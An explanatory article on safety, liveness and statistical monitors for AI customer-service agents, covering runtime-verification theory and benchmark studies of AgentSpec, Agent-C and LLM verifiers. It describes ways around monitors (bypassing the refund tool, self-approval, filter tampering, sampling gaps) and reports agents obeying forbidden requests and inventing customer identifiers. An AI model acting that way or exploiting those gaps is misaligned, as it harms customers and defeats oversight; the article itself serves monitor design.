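# Safety, liveness and statistical monitors for deployed AI agents: what each checks, how late it reports and what it can miss

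## What do the three kinds of monitor watch for?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order, sending a message or moving money, and ordinary software carries them out. Tests before release cover only the cases that the testers thought of, so companies that deploy agents also use monitors to check them while they run. A monitor is separate software that receives a record of what the agent does and raises an alarm when the agent breaks a written requirement.

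The theory of such monitors comes from runtime verification, a field of computer science that is older than language models. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, presents it as a lightweight complement to mathematical proof. A monitor analyses a single execution, so it covers much less than a proof but gives very precise information about that execution. *A Foundation for Runtime Monitoring*, by Francalanza, Aceto and colleagues, mentions uses ranging from monitoring the software of NASA's Mars rover to detecting rule violations in financial systems.

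An operator can watch an agent with three kinds of monitor:

- A per-action monitor checks each action against a rule, before or just after the action takes effect.
- A progress monitor checks at intervals whether the work has advanced, or has finished within a time bound.
- A drift monitor is statistical, and tests whether behaviour over many runs has changed from a baseline.

Each suits a different kind of requirement, and the kind of requirement largely settles how late an alarm comes and which failures raise none.

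### The refund agent

Take an agent that handles customer-service tickets for an online shop. It can read a ticket, look up the order, write to the customer, issue a refund, ask a supervisor for approval, hand the ticket to a person, or close it. The shop sets three requirements:

- (a) The refund limit: the agent refunds no more than $200 in total on any ticket unless an approval is already on record.
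- (b) Resolution: the agent eventually resolves every ticket or hands it to a person.
- (c) The refund rate: the share of tickets that end in a refund stays near its baseline of 5%.

A run, or trace, is the recorded sequence of one agent's events on one task, here one ticket. A short run might contain these events: ticket opened, order found, $120 refunded, message sent, $60 refunded, $50 refunded. The shop's engineers choose what counts as an event. Bartocci and colleagues stress the importance of this choice, because a requirement can refer only to recorded events. They call the code that extracts the events and passes them to the monitor "instrumentation".

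The monitor may block an action or only report it. To block a payment, it has to check the request before the money moves. If the agent requests a $50 refund, the payment software waits for the monitor's result and doesn't pay if the monitor rejects the request. In runtime verification, a set-up is called "synchronous" if the system waits for the monitor after every event. Even a synchronous monitor can't block a payment if it receives the event only after the payment is complete, though it can still hold up the agent's next action. In an asynchronous set-up, the agent carries on while the monitor processes events at its own pace. An offline monitor reads the record after the run has ended. Both may find the excess refund only after the money has gone.

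Blocking a request also changes the rest of the run. The agent may ask for approval, try a smaller refund, or stop working on the ticket. A shop can therefore enforce its refund limit on every request and still leave customers waiting.

### Safety and liveness

The distinction between forbidding something and requiring something goes back to Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, a paper on programs whose parts run at the same time. A safety property, in his terms, states that something will not happen. A liveness property states that something must happen. (A property here is a requirement that a single run either satisfies or violates.)

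Lamport's worked example of safety is a buffer with room for *b* messages. The sender must never put a message into a full buffer and the receiver must never take one from an empty buffer, so the number *n* of messages in the buffer must always satisfy 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b*. A condition that must hold at every step is an invariant, the simplest kind of safety property. A program that never moves a message keeps this invariant, so ruling it out requires a liveness property. Lamport's example of a liveness property is termination, which means that the program eventually stops if its input is correct.

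Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned these descriptions into definitions. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, and extend a run that finishes by repeating its last state for ever. A property *P* is then the set of runs that satisfy it. Write *σ* for a run, *σᵢ* for its first *i* states, *α* for any finite beginning and *β* for any infinite continuation:

- *P* is a safety property if, for every run *σ* outside *P*, there is some *i* such that *σᵢβ* lies outside *P* for every *β*.
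- *P* is a liveness property if, for every *α*, there is some *β* such that *αβ* lies in *P*.

Every violation of a safety property shows up in a finite beginning of the run, usually called a bad prefix, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, because every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property.

The refund limit is a safety property. In the short run above, the total is $180 after the second refund and $230 after the third, with no approval on record. The run up to and including the third refund is therefore a bad prefix, and an approval the next morning does not change that. If the state includes the running total and any approval, the limit becomes the invariant that, at every step, the total is at most $200 or an approval is on record. A monitor that checked each refund separately would miss the violation,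 because all three are below $200.

Small changes of wording can move a requirement from one class to the other. Suppose the shop had written that every refund above the limit must receive approval at some time, before or after payment. That would be a liveness property, because no finite record could show a violation when the approval might still arrive.

The requirement that a ticket be resolved, with no deadline, is a liveness property. Say a ticket has been open for three weeks and the agent has sent forty messages. The next event may still resolve it, so the record is not a bad prefix, and another three weeks would not make it one. A monitor can confirm such a requirement but never refute it. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) explains this for the property "eventually, a good state is reached": observation can stop with a definite yes at the first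 good state, and until then the verdict is neither true nor false.

Even a definite yes is possible only if each ticket is treated as its own run. If one run covered an endless queue, resolution would become "every request eventually receives an acknowledgement". Amjad and colleagues show that no finite record can prove or disprove a property of that form, since a later request could always go unanswered.

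There are two ways to get a property that a monitor can refute. If the record contains an event that ends the run for good, the shop can forbid any run to end with its ticket open. This is a safety property, and it catches an agent that gives up, but not one that hangs or loops. To catch those, the shop needs a deadline. "Resolved or handed over within 48 hours" is also a safety property, because if the ticket is still open at the end of hour 48, the record up to that point is a bad prefix.

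### Every requirement on a single run has both parts

Many requirements mix safety and liveness. For example, "the agent verifies the order, and issues no refund before it has done so" has a safety part (no refund before verification) and a liveness part (verification eventually happens). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, meaning any requirement that a single run either satisfies or violates, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The first covers what the agent must never do, the second covers what it must eventually do, and a run satisfies the requirement exactly when it satisfies both. For some requirements, one of the two is trivial and every run satisfies it.

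For a property *P*, the safety part is "the run has no bad prefix of *P*". This lets through every run that satisfies *P*, along with any runs that violate *P* without showing it in a finite prefix. The liveness part excludes exactly those violating runs. A run therefore satisfies *P* if and only if it passes both parts.

The second part is a liveness property, which means that no finite beginning rules it out. If the beginning is a bad prefix of *P*, the safety part already catches every continuation, so none of them is a hidden violation and the second part admits them all. Otherwise, some continuation satisfies *P*, and the second part admits that one. Alpern and Schneider proved the theorem using topology. Amjad and colleagues proved it another way and checked their proof with a proof assistant, software that verifies each step.

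The split into safety and liveness is useful because the safety part, built in this way, covers every violation that a finite record can reveal. A per-action monitor can in principle be responsible for all of these violations. The remaining failures are omissions, which no finite record can prove until somebody sets a time bound. Not every split helps in this way. The same 1985 paper shows that when a system has at least two states, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, but that split is of no use to somebody building a monitor.

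### The refund rate concerns many runs

The theorem covers requirements on single runs, and the refund rate is not one of them. Try to write it as a set of permitted runs. Runs that end in a refund have to be in the set, because the shop expects about one ticket in twenty to end that way. Runs that end without a refund have to be in it as well. The set then contains every run, and an agent that refunded every customer would satisfy it. So the refund rate is neither a safety nor a liveness property in the sense of the definitions: no single run violates it, and only a collection of runs can count as evidence that it has changed. (Runtime verification has a name, hyperproperties, for requirements on sets of traces.)

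A safety rule can cover the refund rate if it treats the whole deployment as one long run and forbids, for example, more than 80 refunds in any block of 1,000 tickets. A monitor can check this rule exactly by counting. But the shop mostly wants to know whether the agent has become more likely to give refunds, and a count only estimates that from a sample. If each ticket independently has a 5% chance of a refund, about a quarter of all batches of 20 tickets will contain at least two refunds, a rate of 10% or more, even if the agent hasn't changed.

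### Soundness, completeness and detection latency

A monitor is sound if every alarm marks a real violation of the stated requirement, and complete if every such violation raises an alarm. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a monitor that never raises an alarm is sound and one that raises an alarm at every action is complete.

Francalanza and colleagues define soundness and completeness for whole systems. Their monitor rejects a system if at least one of its possible executions leads to a rejection, and it is sound if it rejects only systems that violate the requirement. The simpler wording is enough for one run of one agent. Completeness usually refers only to violations because, in their framework, a sound monitor can't report every satisfaction as well as every violation unless the requirement is one that every system meets or that none does. For example, a monitor can report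 when the refund total passes $200, but while the ticket is open it can't certify that the total never will.

A monitor's completeness is relative to the written requirement and the events that reach the monitor. Suppose the agent gives a customer a $300 voucher. The refund limit doesn't mention vouchers, so this is not a violation, and a monitor that raises no alarm is still complete. If the shop's owner objects to such vouchers, the requirement needs a new rule. Now suppose the agent can issue refunds through two payment accounts and the instrumentation covers only one. A $300 refund through the other account violates the requirement as written but raises no alarm. Extending the instrumentation to that account would fix this.

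Soundness depends on the events in the same way. If the monitor adds up refund requests and the bank declines one, it may raise an alarm over money that was never paid out. Neither term applies without qualification to a drift monitor, because chance alone can push a batch of tickets over any threshold or keep it under. At best, such a monitor has a known rate of false alarms and a known chance of detecting a change of a given size.

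Some papers on agents use "completeness" differently, to mean how much of a plan the checks cover. If there is a check for every step, the checks are complete in that sense, but they may still miss violations within a step.

Detection latency is the time, or the number of actions or runs, between a violation and its alarm. For the refund limit, it is measured from the refund that takes the total past $200. A monitor that blocks that refund prevents the violation, so there is no latency to measure. An asynchronous monitor may be a few actions behind, and an offline one reports only when someone starts it after the run is over. For resolution, there is no violation to measure from until the shop sets a deadline and it passes, and by then the agent may have been stuck for most of the 48 hours. For the refund rate, latency is measured from the change in behaviour and is most naturally counted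 in runs. If the rate rises from 5% to 8% and the alarm comes 600 tickets later, the latency is 600 runs, and about 48 of those tickets will have ended in a refund instead of the usual 30.

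## What can a monitor that checks every action guarantee?

A per-action monitor can catch every violation of a safety property at the earliest possible action. Any run that breaks the property has a shortest bad prefix. If the monitor keeps the history and tests after each event whether any continuation could still satisfy the property, it raises its alarm on the last event of that prefix. Detecting bad prefixes must be computable, a condition that Bartocci and colleagues credit to Kim and others. The refund limit meets it easily because the test needs only an addition and a comparison.

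### Three verdicts and how to compute them

Engineers often write requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". LTL judges infinite runs, whereas a monitor only ever has a finite beginning. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore defined a three-valued version, LTL₃. For a formula *φ* and a finite beginning *t*, the verdict is:

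- true, if *tu* satisfies *φ* for every infinite continuation *u*;
- false, if *tu* violates *φ* for every infinite continuation *u*;
- not yet known, written "?", in all other cases.

The verdicts true and false are final, since no later event can change them. Amjad and colleagues treat "?" as the absence of an answer rather than a third truth value. For a safety property such as the refund limit, an operator can read "?" as "no violation so far".

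A monitor can compute these verdicts by formula progression. After each event, it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. Take the earlier requirement that the agent verifies the order and issues no refund before it has done so. In LTL this is "no refund *until* verified". To progress a formula "*φ* until *ψ*" through one event, the monitor replaces it with

*ψ′* or (*φ′* and (*φ* until *ψ*)),

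where *φ′* and *ψ′* are what the event leaves of *φ* and *ψ*. In this example each of them becomes simply true or false:

- If the agent sends a message, the result is "false or (true and the original formula)". This simplifies to the original formula, so the verdict is still "?".
- If the agent verifies the order, the result begins "true or", which makes the whole formula true.
- If the agent issues a refund first, the result is "false or (false and the original formula)", which is false.

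If an agent never verifies or refunds, the formula never changes. The agent violates the liveness part of the requirement, but the verdict stays at "?".

Bauer and Falcone stated without proof that progression gives the same verdicts as LTL₃. Amjad and colleagues proved it and checked the proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They showed that the rewritten formula is a tautology (true of every run) exactly when the events so far guarantee the original formula, and a contradiction exactly when those events form a bad prefix. Progression is therefore sound and complete for everything that can be determined from a finite record.

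The theorem assumes that the monitor detects every tautology and every contradiction. Practical monitors often use simpler rules. For example, "the next action is a refund or the next action is not a refund" is true before the agent does anything, but a monitor that simplifies one step at a time detects this only after the next event. It is equally late to detect that "the next action is a refund and the next action is not a refund" is false. A monitor can detect every tautology and contradiction by translating the formula and its negation into automata and testing whether each accepts any run, but this is slow. Some simplification is still needed, because without it the formula can grow exponentially. An engineer may therefore accept a slightly late verdict to get a faster monitor.

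### An automaton for the refund limit

The refund limit doesn't need a general method, because a small automaton can check it. An automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them. This one has a state for each running total from $0 to $200 and one more state called "approved". It starts at $0 for every ticket and follows these rules:

- On a refund of *x* dollars when the total is *s*, move to *s* + *x* if that is at most 200. Otherwise there is no move, and the automaton rejects the run.
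- On an approval, move to "approved" and accept every later event.
- On any other event, stay in the same state.

Suppose the agent requests two $150 refunds on one ticket, with no approval. The table compares the automaton with a monitor that checks each refund separately.

| Event | Check of the refund alone | Running total | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket opened | nothing to check | $0 | accepts |
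| First $150 refund requested | passes, 150 ≤ 200 | $150 | accepts |
| Second $150 refund requested | passes, 150 ≤ 200 | would be $300 | rejects |

If the monitor receives the request before the money moves, the customer gets $150. If it receives only completed payments, the same automaton raises its alarm just after the second one, when the shop is already $100 over its limit.

The automaton needs little memory. With refunds in whole dollars, it has 202 states, because it doesn't need to track totals above $200 or keep the total once there is an approval. Some safety properties need unbounded memory. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider gives the example of a variable that must equal the sum of all its earlier values at every step. He expected this to matter little in practice, because the security policies in real use needed only modest storage.

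### Stopping the agent

Schneider called automata of this kind security automata and used them to enforce policies. The monitor receives each step that a program is about to take. If the automaton has a transition for that step, the monitor allows the step. Otherwise, it terminates the program. Schneider's example has two states and forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file.

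He showed that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A monitor observes one execution, so the policy must be a condition on single executions. The monitor can't see future steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so it must forbid any beginning that would be unacceptable if the run ended there, even if a later step would have fixed the problem. Any rejection must also come after a finite number of steps. A policy that meets all these conditions is a safety property. Basin (2012) gives history-based access control, where past actions decide whether the next one is permitted, as an example of an enforceable policy. The refund limit is a rule of this type. Some safety properties can't be enforced, however. A deadline is one example, because a monitor can't stop time from passing.

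Such enforcement can't force an action, as another of Schneider's examples shows. Once a customer has paid, the policy forbids the seller to do anything except provide the service. The automaton blocks every other action, but a seller who takes no further action doesn't violate the policy. Similarly, a monitor can stop the refund agent from closing a ticket before it issues a promised refund, but it can't make the agent issue the refund.

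Two security automata running side by side enforce both policies, so the shop can add a rule about closing tickets without changing the refund limit. The shop may also prefer to block only the bad request and let the agent continue. Schneider found that this option does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies, as long as the monitor may still halt the program when the blocked request has no acceptable substitute.

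### Holding actions back

A monitor with more ways to intervene can enforce more policies. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) sets two conditions for successful enforcement. Soundness requires the monitor's output to obey the policy, and transparency requires a run that already obeys the policy to keep its meaning. In terms of alarms, the paper's soundness corresponds to completeness, because no violation gets through, and its transparency corresponds to soundness, because the monitor doesn't interfere without a violation.

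Read strictly, "unchanged" means that the monitor must let out exactly the same actions in the same order. Under this reading, a monitor that can only halt the program enforces exactly the safety properties that meet two conditions: the empty run satisfies the property, and a program can decide whether any given finite run does.

Ligatti and colleagues then studied edit automata, which can also suppress actions and insert them. Such a monitor can return a success message to the agent, hold the action back, and carry it out later if the run turns out to be valid. Suppose one approval covers the whole ticket under the looser refund rule, a liveness property that lets the approval come after the payment. A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce this rule without also stopping refunds that a supervisor would have approved the next day. An edit automaton lets the first $150 through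 and holds the second. It releases the second payment if the approval arrives and never sends it otherwise, so it enforces the rule without having to make anyone approve the refund.

This technique covers a class of properties called infinite renewal. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings satisfy it. The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. The looser refund rule belongs to it, but would not if every large refund needed its own approval. The agent could then always request another large refund before the supervisor approved the last one. Each refund would eventually be approved, but at no moment after the first request would all of them be approved, so the monitor could never release the queue. Ligatti and colleagues make this argument about resources that a program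 opens and must eventually close.

A monitor also can't hold back an email and wait for the reply, because the customer never received the email. The standard construction releases actions in their original order, so while a refund is suspended, it holds every later action too, including messages to the customer. For the refund agent, the technique therefore suits a short wait for a supervisor better than a long conversation with the customer.

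### What the guarantee depends on

A monitor can guarantee that no violation escapes only if every relevant action passes through it, a requirement known in computer security as complete mediation. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, and he warned that some of these may be buried deep in the system. An agent that can run its own code might bypass the refund tool by contacting the payment service directly. Sampling also breaks the requirement. Bartocci and colleagues describe monitors that record only some events to reduce overhead. If such a monitor misses the first of two $150 refunds, its total after the second is only $150 and it raises no alarm. A statistical model can estimate the probability of a violation despite the missing events, but it can't guarantee that none escaped.

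If the shop adds a tool for goodwill credits and forgets to update the automaton, the monitor may receive an event it has no rule for. Under Schneider's design, a missing move counts as a violation and the agent stops, which can interrupt harmless work. In the framework of Francalanza and colleagues, the monitor returns an inconclusive verdict and the system carries on unmonitored for the rest of the run. The automaton above has a rule for "any other event", so it ignores the credit and keeps counting refunds. The shop has to choose deliberately among these responses, because a catch-all rule written for harmless events will also let a new kind of payment through.

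The monitor must also receive accurate records of events, and the agent must not be able to alter the monitor. Amounts should come from the payment software, because a mistake in the agent's own summary would make the monitor's total wrong. Approvals should come from a record the agent can't write to, since otherwise it could approve its own refunds. Schneider calls for isolation, meaning the monitored program can't change the automaton's state or rules.

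The history must contain enough information to decide whether an action breaks the rule. A monitor can't enforce "Refund no more than the customer would have accepted", because no event records that amount. It also can't enforce rules about the flow of information, such as a rule that no reply to one customer may depend on another customer's data. Whether a reply depends on that data is determined by what the agent would have written if the data had been different, which the history of a single run can't show, however complete it is. Schneider points out that monitors which claim to enforce such policies actually enforce a stricter safety rule. For example, the shop could forbid the agent to write to anybody after it has opened a second customer's record. This would prevent many leaks, but it would also block harmless replies.

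Finally, the rule has to match what the shop intended. The automaton applies the refund limit "unless an approval is already on record", as written, so a supervisor who approves a $250 refund also permits a $5,000 one on the same ticket. The limit also applies to each ticket separately, so a customer who opens two tickets about one order can collect $150 on each. No proof about the monitor will expose these mistakes, but testing the rule might. Schneider notes that a policy written as a security automaton can be tested simply by running it, and the shop can run this one on last year's tickets to see which payments it would have allowed.

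### Guarantees for violations only

The refund monitor can report every violation but can't certify good behaviour. Francalanza and colleagues call such a monitor violation-complete, and they use a system that does nothing to argue against requiring monitors to certify every satisfaction as well. That system satisfies "never performs action *a*", so a monitor that certified every satisfaction would have to accept it before observing any event. The monitor would then accept every system at that point, including those that go on to perform *a*, so it would be unsound.

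This argument relies on the possibility that a run stops. Amjad and colleagues assume instead that another event always follows, which lets a monitor definitely determine whether some useful requirements are met or violated. For example, the requirement "the agent's first action is to look up the order" is settled after one action. If the agent may crash before that action, the monitor could wait forever without reaching a verdict.

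For some requirements on what an agent is able to do, no sound monitor is violation-complete. Suppose the shop requires every agent to be unable to approve refunds or unable to pay them. A faulty agent might approve a refund in one run and pay one in another. A monitor that rejected it after seeing only one of these runs would also reject permitted agents that can do only one of these things. Francalanza and colleagues prove that a formula of this shape has no adequate monitor. They also identify a restricted grammar that can express every requirement that has a sound monitor complete for violations or for satisfactions. Every requirement written in that grammar has such a monitor, so an engineer who uses it needs no separate proof that one exists.

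### Where delays come from

Even a monitor that detects a violation at the earliest possible event reports it with some delay, partly because evaluating the event takes time. If the events are individual machine instructions, the monitor has to run at every one of them, which Schneider expected to add a lot of overhead. Checks at system calls, the points where a program asks the operating system for something, add much less. An agent's tool calls resemble system calls in this respect. Only refunds and approvals can change the state of the refund automaton, so the payment software doesn't need to forward anything else to the monitor. Schneider describes how this filtering reduces overhead, but also notes that anyone who can tamper with the filter can defeat the monitor.

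Missing information causes a different delay, which a faster computer doesn't shorten. The monitor can't add a refund in euros to the total until it has an exchange rate. When events come from several machines, Bartocci and colleagues note, the monitor may receive only a partial order of the events. Suppose an approval and a $250 refund reach the monitor from different servers at about the same time. The refund is permitted only if the approval came first. The monitor can hold the payment until the order is clear, which delays the customer's refund, or let the payment through and report any violation afterwards.

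Conditions can also change between the check and the action. Suppose the agent sends both $150 requests at once, and the monitor adds a refund to the total only when the payment is complete. The monitor checks both requests against a total of $0 and approves them, and the shop pays $300. The monitor detects the violation only after the second payment is complete. To prevent this, it can check the total, approve the refund and add it to the total in one indivisible step, then subtract it if the bank declines the payment.

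Delaying an action makes this gap longer. Ligatti and colleagues warn that some actions behave differently if the monitor releases them later. A refund that waits two days for approval may reach a customer whose bank has already reversed the original charge. If a rule depends on facts like these, the monitor has to check the rule again just before the payment.

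## How well do per-action monitors work on language-model agents?

The refund limit is an unusually simple rule. A shop's full policy may run to several pages, and the agent still has to finish its work after the monitor blocks a request. Researchers who test per-action monitors on language-model agents therefore measure how many violations get through and how many tasks the agent completes without a violation.

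### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the kind of event that activates it), a predicate (a true-or-false test) and an enforcement action. For the refund limit, the trigger would be a refund request, the predicate would test whether the request breaks the limit, and the enforcement action would block the payment. AgentSpec works inside LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, where it intercepts the agent's steps and applies the rules.

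Developers can write the predicates themselves or have a language model write them as Python functions. One example in the paper is a rule that a household robot must not throw valuables into the garbage can. No developer can list every valuable object, so a generated predicate may cover cases that a handwritten one would miss. The monitor then depends on the generated code being correct.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code and all hazardous actions by agents that control a robot or simulated body. AgentSpec achieved full compliance in tests on autonomous driving. Each rule took milliseconds to evaluate.

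### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor for rules about the order of actions. These rules can refer to earlier actions, their results and the current contents of a database. For example, under one rule the agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer.

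When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the record of the run, then translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. It passes these to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together. The solver looks for a continuation of the run that satisfies every rule. If one exists, the call goes ahead; otherwise, the call would complete a bad prefix, and Agent-C discards it.

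The model then tries again. With open-weight models, whose internal probabilities are available, Agent-C goes back to the start of the rejected call and generates a different one. Commercial providers don't expose all of these probabilities, so Agent-C has to send their models the whole prompt again. If every attempt fails, Agent-C puts an error message in the record for the model to read at its next step.

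Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the run within the rules. They call this soundness, but in the terms used here it is completeness. Agent-C allows a call only if the solver returns a positive answer, so it blocks the call if the solver reaches its two-minute time limit. The proof assumes that no other process changes the database in the meantime.

Agent-C's language can also require an action to happen later, such as closing a file after opening it. This is a liveness requirement, so Agent-C can detect a missing action only when the agent tries to finish. Agent-C then ends the session with an error.

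Kamath and colleagues ran their tests on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools, another language model plays the customer, and a task counts as complete if the database ends in the right state. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In the table, conformance is the share of runs with no violation, and utility is the share that complete the task with no violation. Runs with Agent-C had 100% conformance in every case.

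| Model | Shop: conformance without Agent-C | Shop: utility without → with | Airline: conformance without Agent-C | Airline: utility without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 11.3% → 42.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 35.3% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 71.3% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% → 43.5% |

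The proof predicts the perfect conformance, so the utility figures are more informative. They show that the agents completed more tasks within the rules, but not that monitoring made them better at the work itself, because an unmonitored run that completes its task but breaks a rule counts as zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7.0% of its unmonitored shop runs. If all of those runs completed their tasks, its total completion rate without monitoring was 83.5%, higher than the 80.5% it reached with Agent-C.

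Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each domain. In each task, the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in five of the 17 shop tasks. In one scenario, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, and the agent tried to send it there although its instructions prohibited this. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the customer to a person. No model completed a forbidden request under Agent-C.

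The same experiments included AgentSpec, with the policies rewritten in its language. With the Qwen3 models on ordinary tasks, its conformance was 65% to 86%, well below the results in the survey. Kamath and colleagues explain that AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the state of the tools, such as which card paid for an order. They also developed a competing system and wrote the AgentSpec rules used in the test, and AgentSpec's own developers might have written better ones. AgentSpec still had slightly higher utility than Agent-C on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, at 38.7% against 35.8%.

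With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C, 409 under AgentSpec and 333 with no monitor. Taking two and a half minutes longer than with no monitor would rarely matter for a refund ticket, unless the customer was waiting in a live chat.

### The Verifier Tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, used the same benchmark and got much worse results. Their monitor, the verifier, is a language model with instructions to approve or reject each proposed action. They tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three set-ups:

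- a plain agent, whose actions take effect immediately;
- an agent with a planner and a verifier that has only general instructions;
- the same arrangement, with the benchmark's policy added to the verifier's instructions.

One model plays every role in a run. After a rejection, the agent receives the verifier's criticism and tries again, with up to three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejects all three, the last proposal goes through anyway. Each of the 165 tasks was run three times with each of two models in each of three set-ups, for a total of 2,970 runs. A run counted as safe if an audit of its record found no violation. The table compares the plain agent with the agent whose verifier had the policy.

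| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, but the best rate of safe completion in any set-up was 5.3%. They call this difference the safety-capability gap. The "verifier tax" is the extra computation. The set-ups with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the plain agent and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Part of this increase comes from the planner,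 which the plain agent doesn't have.

Safe runs were no more common without the verifier than with it, so the table doesn't show that the verifier reduced safe completion. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless list the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate) and explain it by saying that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes. If that were the main cause, unsafe completions should be more common with a verifier, but for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, they made up 21.2% of runs without one and 20.9% with one.

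Most of the violations were invented identifiers, which made up over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the shop. In one run, a customer didn't want to give personal details and asked for another way to verify the account. The agent searched for "John Doe" with postcode 12345, the test software accepted the search, and the run counted as a completed task. This run had no verifier, so the agent wasn't reacting to a block.

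The verifier's reported success in stopping 94% of violations is hard to reconcile with the finding that nearly every completed task still contained one. The most likely explanation is that the verifier didn't recognise invented identifiers. Sah and colleagues note that a verifier working only from text struggles to establish where an identifier came from. The audit may also have been too strict, because it counted any identifier that didn't come from retrieved data as a violation. Taken literally, that rule covers even an order number that the customer typed correctly.

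As a remedy, the paper proposes "strict grounding gates", fixed rules that reject any identifier missing from the run's earlier results, but it does not test them. For the refund agent, such a rule could require the order number in a refund request to match an order the agent has already looked up for that customer. The first lookup would need an exception, because the customer has to supply the email address or order number.

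The models also rarely recovered after a block, with recovery rates ranging from about 21% in the simpler tasks to near zero in the shop. Some of these rates rest on very few cases. For example, GPT-OSS-20B's recovery rate of zero after safety rejections in the shop is based on three rejections. The models were also weak without any block. Among runs with a verifier, 21.3% succeeded when they had no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% when they had only rejections, 13.1% when they had only tool errors, and 7.7% when they had both. Rejections may be more common on harder tasks, so even the small difference between 21.3% and 18.7% may not be caused by the verifier.

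The rule that lets a third rejected proposal through had little effect. Only 28 runs reached that point, and one of them completed its task. In a separate test with GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, raising the limit from 30 turns to 80 brought no further gain.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The size of the agent's model can't explain the difference alone. Qwen3-8B is smaller than both models in *The Verifier Tax*, and with Agent-C it completed 42.1% of the shop tasks within the rules. The two experiments also differ in several other ways:

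- Agent-C's solver checks formal rules against the database, whereas the verifier is the agent's own small model with a different prompt.
- Agent-C never lets a rejected call through, and with open-weight models it generates a replacement on the spot. This helps: when Kamath and colleagues made Qwen3-8B start again from the prompt instead, its utility in the shop fell from 42.1% to 36.5%.
- The definitions of a violation are different. Agent-C's published rule for opening an order requires a successful customer lookup but doesn't ask where the email address came from. A run with a lucky guess could therefore count as compliant for Agent-C and as a violation for Sah and colleagues.
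- Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer in the Agent-C tests, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did so in the others. A customer who gives confused answers can make any agent fail.

Neither experiment isolates these causes. Kamath and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they tested DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether behaviour follows a written policy, on the same Qwen3 agents and tasks as Agent-C. Conformance rose to between 66% and 80%, but many violations still got through. On the shop tasks, utility fell below that of the unmonitored agent for all three models, for example from 25.5% to 9.6% with Qwen3-32B. On the airline tasks, it stayed about the same or rose. A judge can therefore miss violations and also disrupt legitimate work, though how much it disrupts depends on the task.

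Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a system from medicine for rating how certain a finding is, to assess the evidence for nine principal claims in the field. The verifier tax and the claim that rule enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains both received the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means that the true figures are likely to be substantially different from those reported. They found no independent replication of Sah and colleagues' results, but they did find a similar pattern on another benchmark, where the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while fully respecting the safety constraints. A later check found ten eligible studies that their survey's first search had missed.

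### Fixed rules and model judges

A fixed rule can use anything that the software records in a definite form, such as an amount, an account owner or the order of two actions. It always gives the same verdict for the same record, and a proof can cover it. A model judge can also apply requirements that depend on the meaning of free text. For example, if the shop forbids the agent to promise refunds it isn't authorised to give, a list of forbidden phrases would miss most such promises because they can be worded in so many ways. A judge may recognise them, but no proof limits how often it is wrong.

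Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, compared both kinds of monitor on a self-driving model that writes a short explanation of each planned manoeuvre. The monitor checks whether the planned path matches the explanation. It should raise an alarm, for example, if the model writes that it will change lanes but plans to stay in its lane. They tested the monitors on 100 recorded plans with sound explanations, 26 of which human annotators had marked as mismatched. The fixed rules looked up phrases from the explanation in a dictionary and compared them with labels computed from the path. The judges in the table received the explanation, the path and the car's position relative to its lane.

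| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74 matching plans) | Median time per check |
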